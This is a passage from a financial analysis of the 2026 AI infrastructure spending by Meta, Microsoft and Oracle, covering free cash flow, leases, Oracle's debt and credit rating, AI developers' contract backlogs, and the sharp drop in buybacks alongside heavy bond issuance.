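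Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) sets out the terms of the new Class C shares, which will exist from 19 January 2027. Meta will give shareholders one for each share they already own, much like a share split. Someone with a share worth $600 would have two worth about $300 each, and Meta would receive no money. Meta could then raise cash by selling more Class C shares on the market, which would reduce existing shareholders' portion of future profits but leave their votes unchanged. Meta did not ask other shareholders to vote on the plan, because companies controlled by Zuckerberg and his wife held 56.1% of the votes and had already approved it.

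The committee accepted that Meta had enough money for its current needs. It argued that "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies raising money for the same purpose. The concern is reasonable, since Alphabet had raised about $50 billion from shares in June alone. It is a reason to raise money early but does not explain why the shares should have no votes.

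Zuckerberg also did not need non-voting shares to keep his majority of the votes. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before he lost it. The share counts in Meta's filing support this. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new shares with one vote each to reduce his share of the votes from 60.6% to 50%, which would raise about $700 billion at just under $600 a share. The non-voting Class C shares therefore mainly protect the size of his majority.

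Class C shares may also benefit Zuckerberg by letting him sell part of his stake to pay a possible wealth tax without giving up any votes. He had told directors that he might leave California because of the tax, which could cost him billions. An agreement with Meta restricts when he can sell many of the Class C shares.

Union pension funds and other shareholders have sued in Delaware to stop Meta's non-voting share plan. According to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, they argue that it would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of shares while securing his control. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, quotes their complaint that he "has always been fixated with his control". If Zuckerberg sold much of his stake, he would still decide how much Meta spends on AI but would bear less of any loss from that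 spending.

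## Microsoft: the company that still had cash left over

Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to September 2026, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Its operations brought in $58 billion, and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call.

The surplus was $7.1 billion smaller than a year earlier. In billions of dollars:

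| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.1 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Cash capex | −19.4 | −35.8 | −39.4 |
| Free cash flow | 25.7 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| Total capex, including new finance leases | about 35 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| New finance leases | about 11 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The 2025 cash flows come from VectorShift, and the June-quarter figures come from Microsoft's (2026) July earnings call. CIO Dive describes the $11 billion in the first column as spending on longer-term assets such as large data centre sites, but it was almost certainly the quarter's finance leases, because long-lived assets as a whole made up about half of the $35 billion.

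Microsoft's free cash flow has fallen modestly over full fiscal years. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 gives operating cash flow of $182.9 billion and cash capex of $115.9 billion, which leaves free cash flow of $67.0 billion. Two years earlier, free cash flow was $74.1 billion and capex was $44.5 billion.

### Why there are two capex figures

Microsoft's total capex of $45.2 billion includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, which add capacity with little cash paid at signing. The other $37.8 billion was property and equipment that Microsoft bought. Its cash payments were $1.6 billion higher than that, probably because it was also paying for earlier deliveries.

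Microsoft's cash capex doubled in a year, while its total capex rose by only 30%. According to 王, Microsoft attributed the difference to the time between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of finance leases.

Microsoft tends to buy its chips and lease its buildings. About three-quarters of its capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier. The remaining $11 billion or so went on long-lived assets. Finance leases in the June quarter were mostly for large data centre sites. If that was still true in the September quarter, Microsoft leased around two-thirds of its new long-lived assets.

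### A more profitable business

Microsoft brought in more cash than any of the other three companies and spent far less than Amazon or Alphabet. These are the third-quarter figures in billions of dollars, with Meta's capex including its lease principal:

| | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
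| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |

Microsoft's free cash flow was $27.7 billion higher than Alphabet's. Higher operating cash flow accounts for $15.7 billion of the difference and lower capex for the other $12.0 billion. Without Alphabet's European Union fine, the gap in operating cash flow would have been $10.5 billion. Lower capex explains about 70% of the difference between Microsoft's free cash flow and Amazon's.

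Microsoft's operating cash flow is higher because its business is very profitable. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its October results release, shows operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion, a margin of 50%, compared with 32% at Alphabet. Much of Microsoft's revenue still comes from software subscriptions, which require relatively few physical assets. Microsoft turned 63% of its revenue into operating cash flow in the quarter, while Alphabet turned 33%. At Alphabet's rate, Microsoft would have had about $31 billion of operating cash flow and a free cash flow deficit of nearly $9 billion.

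Some of the recent growth in Microsoft's cash flow came from paying tax later. In fiscal 2026 it charged $32.2 billion of tax against its profit, but deferred $14.2 billion of it. The year before, deferred tax had reduced operating cash flow by $7.1 billion. This swing of $21.2 billion equals 45% of the year's growth in operating cash flow. The 2025 tax law that helped Alphabet is probably the main cause, though some of the deferred tax must relate to unrealised gains on investments. Once equipment purchases level off, Microsoft will have fewer new deductions under the law and will pay more tax.

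Even so, profitability is the best of the three explanations. Microsoft calculates its 50% operating margin before tax, so deferred tax can't account for it.

### Leases and rented capacity

If Microsoft had bought everything it acquired through finance leases in the quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $11.2 billion instead of $18.6 billion. This assumes it paid the full $7.4 billion at once and its operating cash flow stayed the same. The purchase price could have been higher, because companies record a lease at the present value of its payments, which may not cover the whole cost of a building.

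Finance leases were 16% of Microsoft's total capex in the quarter, compared with about 2% of Amazon's. But Microsoft's share was down from nearly a third a year earlier, so a shift towards finance leases can't have kept its free cash flow positive.

However, the $7.4 billion probably leaves out some leases that Microsoft would have counted before an accounting change. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. BTW Media reports that this moved enough future leases out of the finance category to cut expected capex for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, with no change in the underlying investment.

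The reason is that US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building that should last 15 years covers all of its life. If the building should last 25 years, the same lease covers 60% and can count as an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of its capex.

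The change will, if anything, lower Microsoft's reported free cash flow in later years, because rent on operating leases is subtracted from free cash flow and principal payments on finance leases are not.

It does affect the estimate of what buying would have cost. The $15 billion of reclassified leases should all fall between July and December, when the new estimate applied. If half fell in the September quarter, buying those assets too would have reduced free cash flow to about $3.7 billion. If nearly all did, free cash flow would have been slightly negative. Both figures leave out the operating leases that Microsoft would have had anyway and the chips it rents from other cloud companies.

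The change also makes the growth in spending plans look smaller than it was. Microsoft's October budget of $170 billion would be about $185 billion on the old basis, so the four companies' budgets rose by around $100 billion between January and October, rather than the $85 billion calculated from the published figures.

Leasing has let Microsoft postpone a large part of the cost of its expansion. At the end of June, it had signed $329.1 billion of data centre leases that had not yet started, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). A year earlier the figure was $92.7 billion. Spread evenly over 15 years, the payments would come to about $22 billion a year, or 12% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026.

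### Late deliveries

Microsoft's total capex for the September quarter was around $5 billion below its plan, partly because other companies delivered capacity late. If all of that capacity had arrived on time and Microsoft had paid cash for it, free cash flow would have been about $13.8 billion.

That is an upper limit, because the late capacity included contracts to rent AI chips from other companies. AlphaSense reports that these contracts have been delayed into the first half of 2027. Microsoft pays for rented chips only as it uses them, and it could have charged its own customers for the extra computing power.

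Microsoft has moved the missing $5 billion of capex into 2027. It spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $41.0 billion in the second and $45.2 billion in the third, so the new full-year budget of $170 billion leaves about $52 billion for the fourth. That fits chief financial officer Amy Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion. The July budget of $175 billion, which included $50 billion for the third quarter, also left about $52 billion for the fourth. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives.

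Late deliveries alone can't explain the surplus, but they matter more when combined with the leases. If Microsoft had paid cash for the late capacity, the finance-leased assets and half of the reclassified assets, it would have had a deficit of about $1 billion. Amazon and Alphabet had larger deficits before any such adjustment.

Microsoft will find it harder to keep free cash flow positive in the December 2026 quarter. Its free cash flow in the same quarter of 2025 was only about $6 billion, calculated by subtracting the other three quarters from the fiscal 2026 total. Cash capex in that quarter was probably around $30 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $36 billion. If operating cash flow grows by 29% again, it will reach $46 billion. Capex of $52 billion, with the same share of finance leases as in the September quarter, would cost about $44 billion in cash and leave about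 $3 billion. If operating cash flow grew by less than about 21%, Microsoft would run a deficit, and the analysts who predicted in May that it would burn cash in at least one quarter would be right.

*Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood expects free cash flow to remain positive for fiscal 2027. This seems achievable. If operating cash flow grows by 20%, Microsoft could spend an average of $60 billion in cash in each of the remaining three quarters before the year's free cash flow reached zero.

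### A heavier balance sheet and a $25 billion bond

Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose from $61 billion in mid-2022 to $191 billion in 2026. In fiscal 2026 alone, its total property and equipment, after depreciation, grew from $205.0 billion to $313.1 billion, or from 33% to 41% of its assets.

Until October 2026, Microsoft paid for this without selling new bonds. It raised no money from debt in fiscal 2025 or 2026. In fiscal 2026, its ordinary debt fell from $43.2 billion to $40.3 billion, and its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion.

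Microsoft's lease obligations grew while its bond debt fell. In mid-2025 it already owed $46.2 billion on finance leases, more than its ordinary debt. "Other long-term liabilities", where it records most of what it owes on these leases, rose by $19.9 billion over the next year.

On the October call, managers said they would consider more financing when the terms were attractive. The next day, as Ehsan reports, Microsoft priced a $25 billion bond sale, its first in US dollars since 2017.

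Although Microsoft still had a surplus, its bond sale looks like preparation for a period in which free cash flow no longer covers shareholder payments and maturing debt. The company returned $10.2 billion through dividends and buybacks in the September quarter, even after cutting buybacks from $5.7 billion to $4.4 billion. That left $8.4 billion of its free cash flow. If free cash flow drops to about $3 billion in the December quarter and the payments stay the same, Microsoft will be roughly $7 billion short. As of June, it also had $9.2 billion of debt due within a year.

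### Azure and the $677 billion backlog

Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, grew 48% to $33.17 billion in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Azure accounted for nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's revenue growth. Microsoft expects Azure's revenue to grow 49% to 50% in the following quarter, before currency effects.

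Azure beat expectations despite the late deliveries. AlphaSense's summary attributes this partly to Foundry, a service for building AI applications, whose revenue more than tripled. Microsoft also got more work out of its existing AI chips and assigned more of its capacity to customers. This kind of growth helps free cash flow because it requires little new equipment, but Microsoft can get only so much from chips it already owns.

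Azure's growth is also moving Microsoft slightly away from the high margins typical of software companies. The gross margin of its cloud products (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying them) fell to 66% as Azure became a larger part of sales, and Microsoft expects about 65% next quarter. If this continues, the high profitability that sets Microsoft apart from Alphabet could slowly shrink, though total operating income was still growing faster than revenue in September.

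Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier but $1 billion less than in June. The company expects to turn about 30% of this, or around $200 billion, into revenue within twelve months.

Microsoft's growth figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least 32% of the backlog in June. Microsoft said in July that the total had grown by 84% in a year, and by 25% without OpenAI. Growth of 84% to $678 billion means the backlog was about $368 billion a year earlier. If none of that earlier amount came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts would have grown to $461 billion, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's share would be higher if it already had large contracts in the backlog in 2025.

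Herrera reports that Anthropic, another large customer, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. AI developers account for a much smaller share of Microsoft's current sales than of its backlog. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models.

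## Oracle: building with borrowed money for contracted customers

Oracle has a much larger deficit for its size than any of the four. In the fiscal year to May 2026, its operations brought in $32.0 billion and it spent $55.7 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow of −$23.7 billion. That deficit was 35% of its revenue, compared with about 5% for Amazon in the year to September. Murugaboopathy and Dogra report that Oracle's capex rose from 47% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026.

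The table combines Oracle's results with capex figures from Fortune (2026), Zacks and Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, in billions of dollars:

| | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to May 2025 | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 |
| Year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 |
| June–August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| June–August 2026 | 23.0 | 28.5 | −5.4 |
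| Year to August 2026 | 46.9 | 75.6 | −28.7 |

Oracle's operating cash flow nearly tripled in the latest quarter, but this overstates the improvement because it includes money customers paid in advance for Oracle to buy them chips. Constellation Research puts capex net of these prepayments at $17.97 billion, which implies that customers prepaid about $10.5 billion. If all of it arrived in that quarter, free cash flow would have been about −$16 billion without it, though Oracle might then have bought fewer chips.

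Oracle's net income still rose 36% to a record $17.0 billion in fiscal 2026, partly because depreciation was only $7.62 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### What Oracle builds, and for whom

Oracle became known for its database software, but its software sales have stopped growing. Oracle (2026) reported in June that software revenue fell 1% to $24.5 billion in fiscal 2026, while revenue from cloud infrastructure (rented computing power and storage) rose 77% to $18.1 billion. Cloud infrastructure growth reached 121% in the following quarter.

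Most of the new capacity is for a few very large customers that sign long contracts before Oracle builds. Oracle (2026) named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among them when it announced its funding plan in February. The largest known contract, which the Financial Times puts at $300 billion, is with OpenAI. Oracle has handed over six of the eight buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model.

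Oracle reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August (Oracle, 2026). That equals more than eight years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate, while Microsoft's backlog of similar size equals less than two years of its revenue. If Oracle's backlog still includes the whole OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounts for 45% of it.

### From construction to cash

Oracle spends most of the money for a contract before it collects much from the customer. Someone first has to secure power and put up a building. If Oracle rents the building, a developer pays to build it and Oracle pays rent later. Oracle then buys the chips. Unless the customer has agreed to prepay, it starts paying for the chips once they are running. Meanwhile, Oracle owes interest on whatever it borrowed.

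A simple example shows how long this takes. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* gives gross margins of 30–40% on AI infrastructure customers, about half of what Oracle earns on ordinary business customers. Suppose Oracle borrows 100 to buy chips that last five years, and charges 46 a year for them. Power and building rent cost 10 a year and depreciation is 20, so the gross margin is 35%. Depreciation uses no cash, which leaves 36 a year to pay lenders. At an interest rate of 7.8%, roughly what Oracle paid on new bonds in November, the loan develops like this:

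| Year | Interest | Cash from the customer, after running costs | Debt at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 36 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 36 | 41.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 36 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 36 | 0, with 26.7 left over |
| 5 | 0 | 36 | 0, with another 36 left over |

The contract is profitable from the first year but produces no spare cash for Oracle until the fourth. As at Amazon, the company as a whole has to wait longer for spare cash if it keeps starting larger contracts.

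Analysts did not expect Oracle to have positive free cash flow before fiscal 2030, the Financial Times reported in May. In its long-range plan, Oracle (2025) expected cloud infrastructure revenue of $34 billion in fiscal 2027, $77 billion in 2028, $129 billion in 2029 and $166 billion in 2030. Nearly three-quarters of that revenue falls in the last two years, but much of the spending comes earlier. Oracle's capex budget for fiscal 2027 is $90 billion to $95 billion. In July the rating agency S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for that year from $24 billion to $42 billion, according to 钛媒体's *标普下调甲骨文评级至BBB-，距离垃圾级仅一步之遥*.

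Oracle has since given a much earlier date. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) reports that chief financial officer Hilary Maxson told investors on 28 October to expect positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Investors had generally expected free cash flow to stay negative through fiscal 2029, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), and the shares rose nearly 11% that day.

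The new date depends on a large cut in spending. Fitch, another rating agency, expects revenue of more than $180 billion in 2029 (东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026)). In fiscal 2026 Oracle turned 47% of its revenue into operating cash flow. At that rate, $180 billion of revenue would produce about $85 billion, and to meet the target Oracle could spend at most $55 billion on capex, around 40% below this year's budget. Prepayments make the target harder to reach, because Oracle will already have received and spent the cash for some of that year's revenue.

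### $88 billion in a year and a half

In February Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 from debt and shares. Over the fiscal year to May it raised $43 billion from debt and $5 billion from shares. In June it said it would need about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027, and its shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading, according to Outlook Business.

Half of that $40 billion came from shares that Oracle sold gradually on the market between June and August. At the October meeting, Maxson promised that Oracle would raise at most another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. She called this "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle" (quoted in Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*).

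Oracle used the whole allowance five days later. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that the company priced 86.2 million new shares at $116 each and $10 billion of bonds at interest rates between 7% and 8.65%. The offer price was 11% below the previous close. At the year's high of $285, Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion in stock by selling 35 million shares. The bonds will cost about $777 million a year in interest, an average rate of 7.8%, while Alphabet paid an average of 4.8% on its dollar bonds in the first half of the year.

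The bond sale also went against Oracle's June statement that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026. The total for fiscal 2027 is still the $40 billion it announced in June, so the new part of the October cap was the promise to raise nothing more in the following three years.

Keeping the promise could be difficult. Ehsan puts Oracle's cash at $36.4 billion and its borrowings at $125.3 billion. The November sales bring the cash to about $56 billion. If S&P's forecast is right, Oracle will use about $37 billion between September and May, and it will pay another $4 billion or so in dividends. It would then enter fiscal 2028 with around $15 billion in cash and at least six more months of negative free cash flow ahead.

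### Getting others to pay first

Oracle can stay within its limit only if customers, suppliers and outside investors pay for much of the construction and equipment. It already uses several such arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Effect on Oracle's free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment for chips | The customer | About zero over time, since the prepayment offsets the capex, but Oracle collects less later |
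| Customer brings its own chips | The customer | No capex, but less revenue |
| Supplier financing | The supplier, which waits for its money | Better now, worse later |
| Off-balance-sheet project | Outside investors | No capex, but rent for years afterwards |

Oracle's AI contracts included $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in June. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that Oracle expects fiscal 2027 capex of no more than $70 billion after prepayments, so customers should cover at least $20 billion of the budget.

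The off-balance-sheet projects, which the Financial Times links to the OpenAI contract, are financed like Meta's Louisiana campus. A separate company borrows the money and Oracle pays over time. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts in September that they should "uncouple" Oracle's capex from how fast it can grow. Oracle can add capacity this way without spending its own cash first, but long leases are hard to escape, and its lenders have to worry about them much as they would about debt.

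### One notch above junk

On 9 July S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds are not allowed to buy debt rated below that, known as "junk". S&P's reasons included rising capex, an uncertain path to profit and heavy dependence on a few customers, according to 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one notch higher, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026).

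Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P was too generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) reports that S&P told investors Oracle's financial ratios were not investment-grade. S&P kept the investment-grade rating because it expects Oracle to collect cash in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts. In the example above, Oracle has nearly repaid its loan by the end of the third year and has spare cash from the fourth.

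Koharki's best argument is that S&P forecasts Oracle's debt to grow by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%. For that to happen, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because companies can add interest on unfinished projects to the cost of the asset instead of charging it as an expense. But the November bonds make a falling average rate look unlikely. Investors were already treating Oracle as a riskier borrower than its rating implied. Koharki notes that insurance against an Oracle default had recently cost more than 2% of the insured debt a year, a level last reached in the 2008 financial crisis.

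S&P could cut Oracle's rating again if the company's free cash flow isn't positive in fiscal 2028. Oracle has promised positive free cash flow only for the second half of that year, so it could keep that promise and still have negative free cash flow for the full year.

### Is a backlog as good as cash?

Oracle tells lenders that customers have already signed contracts for the capacity, and the other cloud companies make the same argument. The Economist's *Big tech is sacrificing its cashflows to prop up the AI boom* (2026) counted $2 trillion of such contracts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in May, up from $730 billion a year earlier. The latest figures total about $2.5 trillion.

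Oracle's contracts are much better than a sales forecast, but the company has to spend money to fulfil them. About half of the $664 billion backlog should become revenue within three years. At a gross margin of 35%, that $332 billion would leave $116 billion before overheads, interest and tax. Some of the backlog will bring in no new cash because customers have already paid.

Oracle also has to deliver what its customers have contracted for. Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) links to a September report, based on one source, that Oracle had invoked a force majeure clause over power delays at a data centre project. Such clauses excuse a company from obligations that outside events stop it from meeting, but the company still owes interest to its lenders.

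The biggest risk is that a customer cannot pay. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Even if OpenAI could spread the Oracle contract over ten years, it would owe $30 billion a year, three-quarters of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

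OpenAI has also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon and, judging by Microsoft's figures, at least $217 billion to Microsoft. Together with the $300 billion for Oracle, that is more than 15 years of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate, or about five years if revenue tripled again. OpenAI can therefore meet its contracts only if it keeps growing very quickly or investors keep funding its losses. Its recent growth makes this possible, but Oracle's lenders are relying on one or the other.

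Anthropic's position looks less stretched. The minimum payments to Amazon and Microsoft in its stock-market filing total about $155 billion, or about $18 billion a year while both contracts run. But Anthropic has other suppliers, and in May The Economist described both developers as burning vast amounts of cash.

These commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic total about $770 billion, or 31% of the combined backlog if the cloud companies count them in full. The Economist wrote that the contracts were mostly with AI developers. That may be true once others such as xAI are included, but the contracts with known values are not enough to prove it.

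The contracts may also be easier to escape than they look. The head of one large lender told The Economist that lawyers often find a very long list of ways for a hyperscaler to leave or renegotiate a data centre lease. AI developers that ran short of money would have even more reason to look for such clauses in their own contracts.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the money behind these contracts may come from the suppliers themselves. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's servers. The supplier then reports revenue and owns a stake in a growing customer, even if no one outside the two companies has paid for anything.

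Nvidia sells chips to Oracle and is also listed among its large customers, so some of what Oracle pays Nvidia may come back as revenue. This is less worrying than lending to a customer that cannot pay, because Nvidia is very profitable and can use computing power in its own work. Suppliers that let Oracle pay later are also, in effect, lending it part of the purchase price.

How much this matters depends on whether enough money comes in from outside. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion and loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of about $20.9 billion, of which customers covered about 48%. The money is therefore far from moving in a closed loop, but OpenAI still needs outside funding for the other half. If investors stopped providing it, OpenAI's suppliers could lose revenue and backlog at the same time, and those that had also invested in OpenAI would lose money on their shares.

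### Renting the capacity to someone else

Oracle answers that demand exceeds supply, so another customer would take the space. Magouyrk told analysts in September that customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips. He said Oracle had renewed or resold all the chip capacity that came up for renewal that quarter, at prices 20% above the old contracts. He also said most of those chips were at least four years old.

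This is good evidence that old chips have kept their value so far, and it suggests that the example's five-year life is not too optimistic. In that example, Oracle still owes 41.4 if the customer stops paying after two years. If a new customer pays the same 46 a year, Oracle loses nothing. Even if rents fall by about 43%, to 26, it can repay the debt over the remaining three years. If rents halve, it ends up about 10 short of repaying the debt.

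But Oracle was reselling chips from before the current boom, when its cloud business was far smaller. It delivered more than 300,000 chips between June and September 2026 alone, and the Abilene campus will have more than 800 megawatts of capacity for a single customer. Few companies could take over a campus that size, and most of the likely candidates are AI developers or cloud companies that serve them.

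Oracle's loss from a default would depend most on the cause. If OpenAI lost its users to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might want Oracle's. If customers in general were unwilling to pay enough for AI, the other developers would cut back too, and rents could fall by well over 43%. Prepayments would reduce the loss, because Oracle would have borrowed less to buy the chips, but it would still owe most of its $125 billion of debt.

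## From asset-light to capital-intensive: fewer buybacks, more debt, new shares

The five companies together spent about $95 billion on capex in 2020, according to FactSet (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion. Revenue and operating cash flow grew much more slowly, so as a group they now spend about the same share of their revenue on capex as an electric utility does.

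| | Capex as share of revenue, 2020 | Capex as share of operating cash flow, 2020 | Capex as share of revenue, 2026 | Capex as share of operating cash flow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 53% | about 26% | 125% |
| Alphabet | 12% | 34% | 40% | 121% |
| Microsoft | 11% | 25% | 43% | 68% |
| Meta | 18% | 41% | 54% | 106% |
| Oracle | 4% | 12% | about 82% | 174% |
| The five | 11% | 37% | 38% | 103% |
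| Verizon (telecoms), 2024 | – | – | 13% | 46% |
| Duke Energy (electricity), 2024 | – | – | 40% | about 100% |

The 2020 figures, and those for Verizon and Duke, come from the companies' annual accounts. For 2026, the table uses the third quarter for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It uses the year to September for Amazon, because its cash flow is seasonal, and the year to May for Oracle, because customers' prepayments swelled its cash flow in the latest quarter. The group's 38% is a full-year forecast by the rating agency S&P, reported in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. The 103% covers the first nine months.

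Duke can spend all its operating cash flow on capex year after year because regulators let it recover the cost, plus a profit, from customers who mostly have no other supplier. Its power lines also last for decades. Processors and servers, which need replacing much sooner, make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026 by FactSet's estimate, up from about 43% in 2022. But the technology companies' operating cash flow grew 29% in a year, far faster than a utility's normally does.

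In July, Murugaboopathy and Dogra calculated from analysts' estimates that the five companies would add $1.57 of capex for every extra dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027. The ratio was worse in the first nine months of 2026, at about $2.30, as capex rose $278 billion from a year earlier and operating cash flow rose only $121 billion.

### What each source of cash costs shareholders

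A company with a cash deficit can spend its savings, pay less to shareholders, borrow, sell new shares or cut other costs.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $25 each and earns $100 a year, or $1 a share. It needs $50 more than its operations bring in. It could spend savings that earn 4%, sell bonds at 5%, sell two new shares, or cancel a $50 buyback it had planned. The table shows how many cents each choice takes off yearly earnings per share, ignoring tax.

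| | Profit stays at $100 | Profit doubles | Profit halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend savings | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sell bonds | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sell new shares | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Cancel a buyback | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

If profit stays the same, issuing bonds, selling new shares and cancelling buybacks cost shareholders nearly the same amount. If the investment succeeds, bonds are better for existing shareholders than new shares, because the interest is fixed, while new shareholders get a permanent share of the higher profit. New shares are safer if it fails, because the company never has to repay them. Cancelling a buyback has almost the same effect as selling shares.

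By this reasoning, managers who were certain that AI would pay off should prefer debt, but Alphabet sold shares even though it had plenty of room to borrow. FactSet's explanation is that selling shares early protects credit ratings and raises money before Anthropic and OpenAI go public and compete for the same investors' money.

Companies can cut other costs instead of borrowing, issuing shares or reducing buybacks, but the savings are small next to capex, as Meta's layoffs showed. FactSet warns that research outside AI could suffer. In May, Goldman Sachs expected the ten largest research spenders in the S&P 500 to raise their research budgets by 27% in 2026, according to the Miami Herald, so there was little sign then of a general squeeze on research.

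### Buybacks almost stop

The five companies cut buybacks first and kept raising dividends, which investors treat as a promise. These are the totals for January to September, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Total paid to shareholders | 115.7 | 50.6 |
| Share of operating cash flow | 27.4% | 9.3% |
| Free cash flow | 143.5 | −14.0 |

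Buybacks fell by 83%, and the share of operating cash flow going to shareholders was the lowest in at least 15 years. Alphabet and Meta bought back $66.5 billion in the 2025 period and nothing in 2026, which accounts for almost all of the decline. Microsoft made nearly all the remaining buybacks.

All these totals come from one Reuters analysis of company filings and figures from LSEG, a financial data provider. 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026) credits Reuters directly. The same numbers appear in Ehsan and in 李's *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* (2026), so the three articles do not independently confirm the totals.

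Separate counts of buybacks add up to about $12.8 billion, close to Reuters' $13.6 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Stock Buybacks Vanish as AI Spending Spree Eats Up Cash* (2026) puts Microsoft's first-quarter purchases at $3.4 billion and reports none at the other three companies. Advisor Perspectives gives about $5 billion for the five companies in the second quarter, down from a peak of $50 billion in late 2021. Microsoft bought back another $4.4 billion in the third quarter.

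Buybacks had been raising earnings per share. The bank ING calculated that Alphabet reduced its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. Dividing the same profit among 9.5% fewer shares raises earnings per share by 10.5%, or about 2% a year. Without buybacks, earnings per share can rise only if profit does, and depreciation on the new data centres is rising. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients that investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If he is right, the end of buybacks could concern investors more than the cash deficit that caused it.

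### Around $300 billion of new bonds

To cover the $14 billion deficit and the $50.6 billion they paid to shareholders over the nine months, the five companies needed about $65 billion from savings or investors, but they borrowed several times that amount.

Advisor Perspectives puts Big Tech's debt issuance at nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025. In the third quarter, Amazon issued another $48.1 billion and Alphabet about $29 billion. Microsoft and Oracle then sold a combined $35 billion of bonds. Allowing for some overlap between these counts, the total by early November was around $300 billion.

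S&P's figures are lower, at $115 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $70 billion for all of 2025. The DESK describes these as direct issuance, so S&P may have left out debt sold through other entities. Borrowing rose very quickly by both counts.

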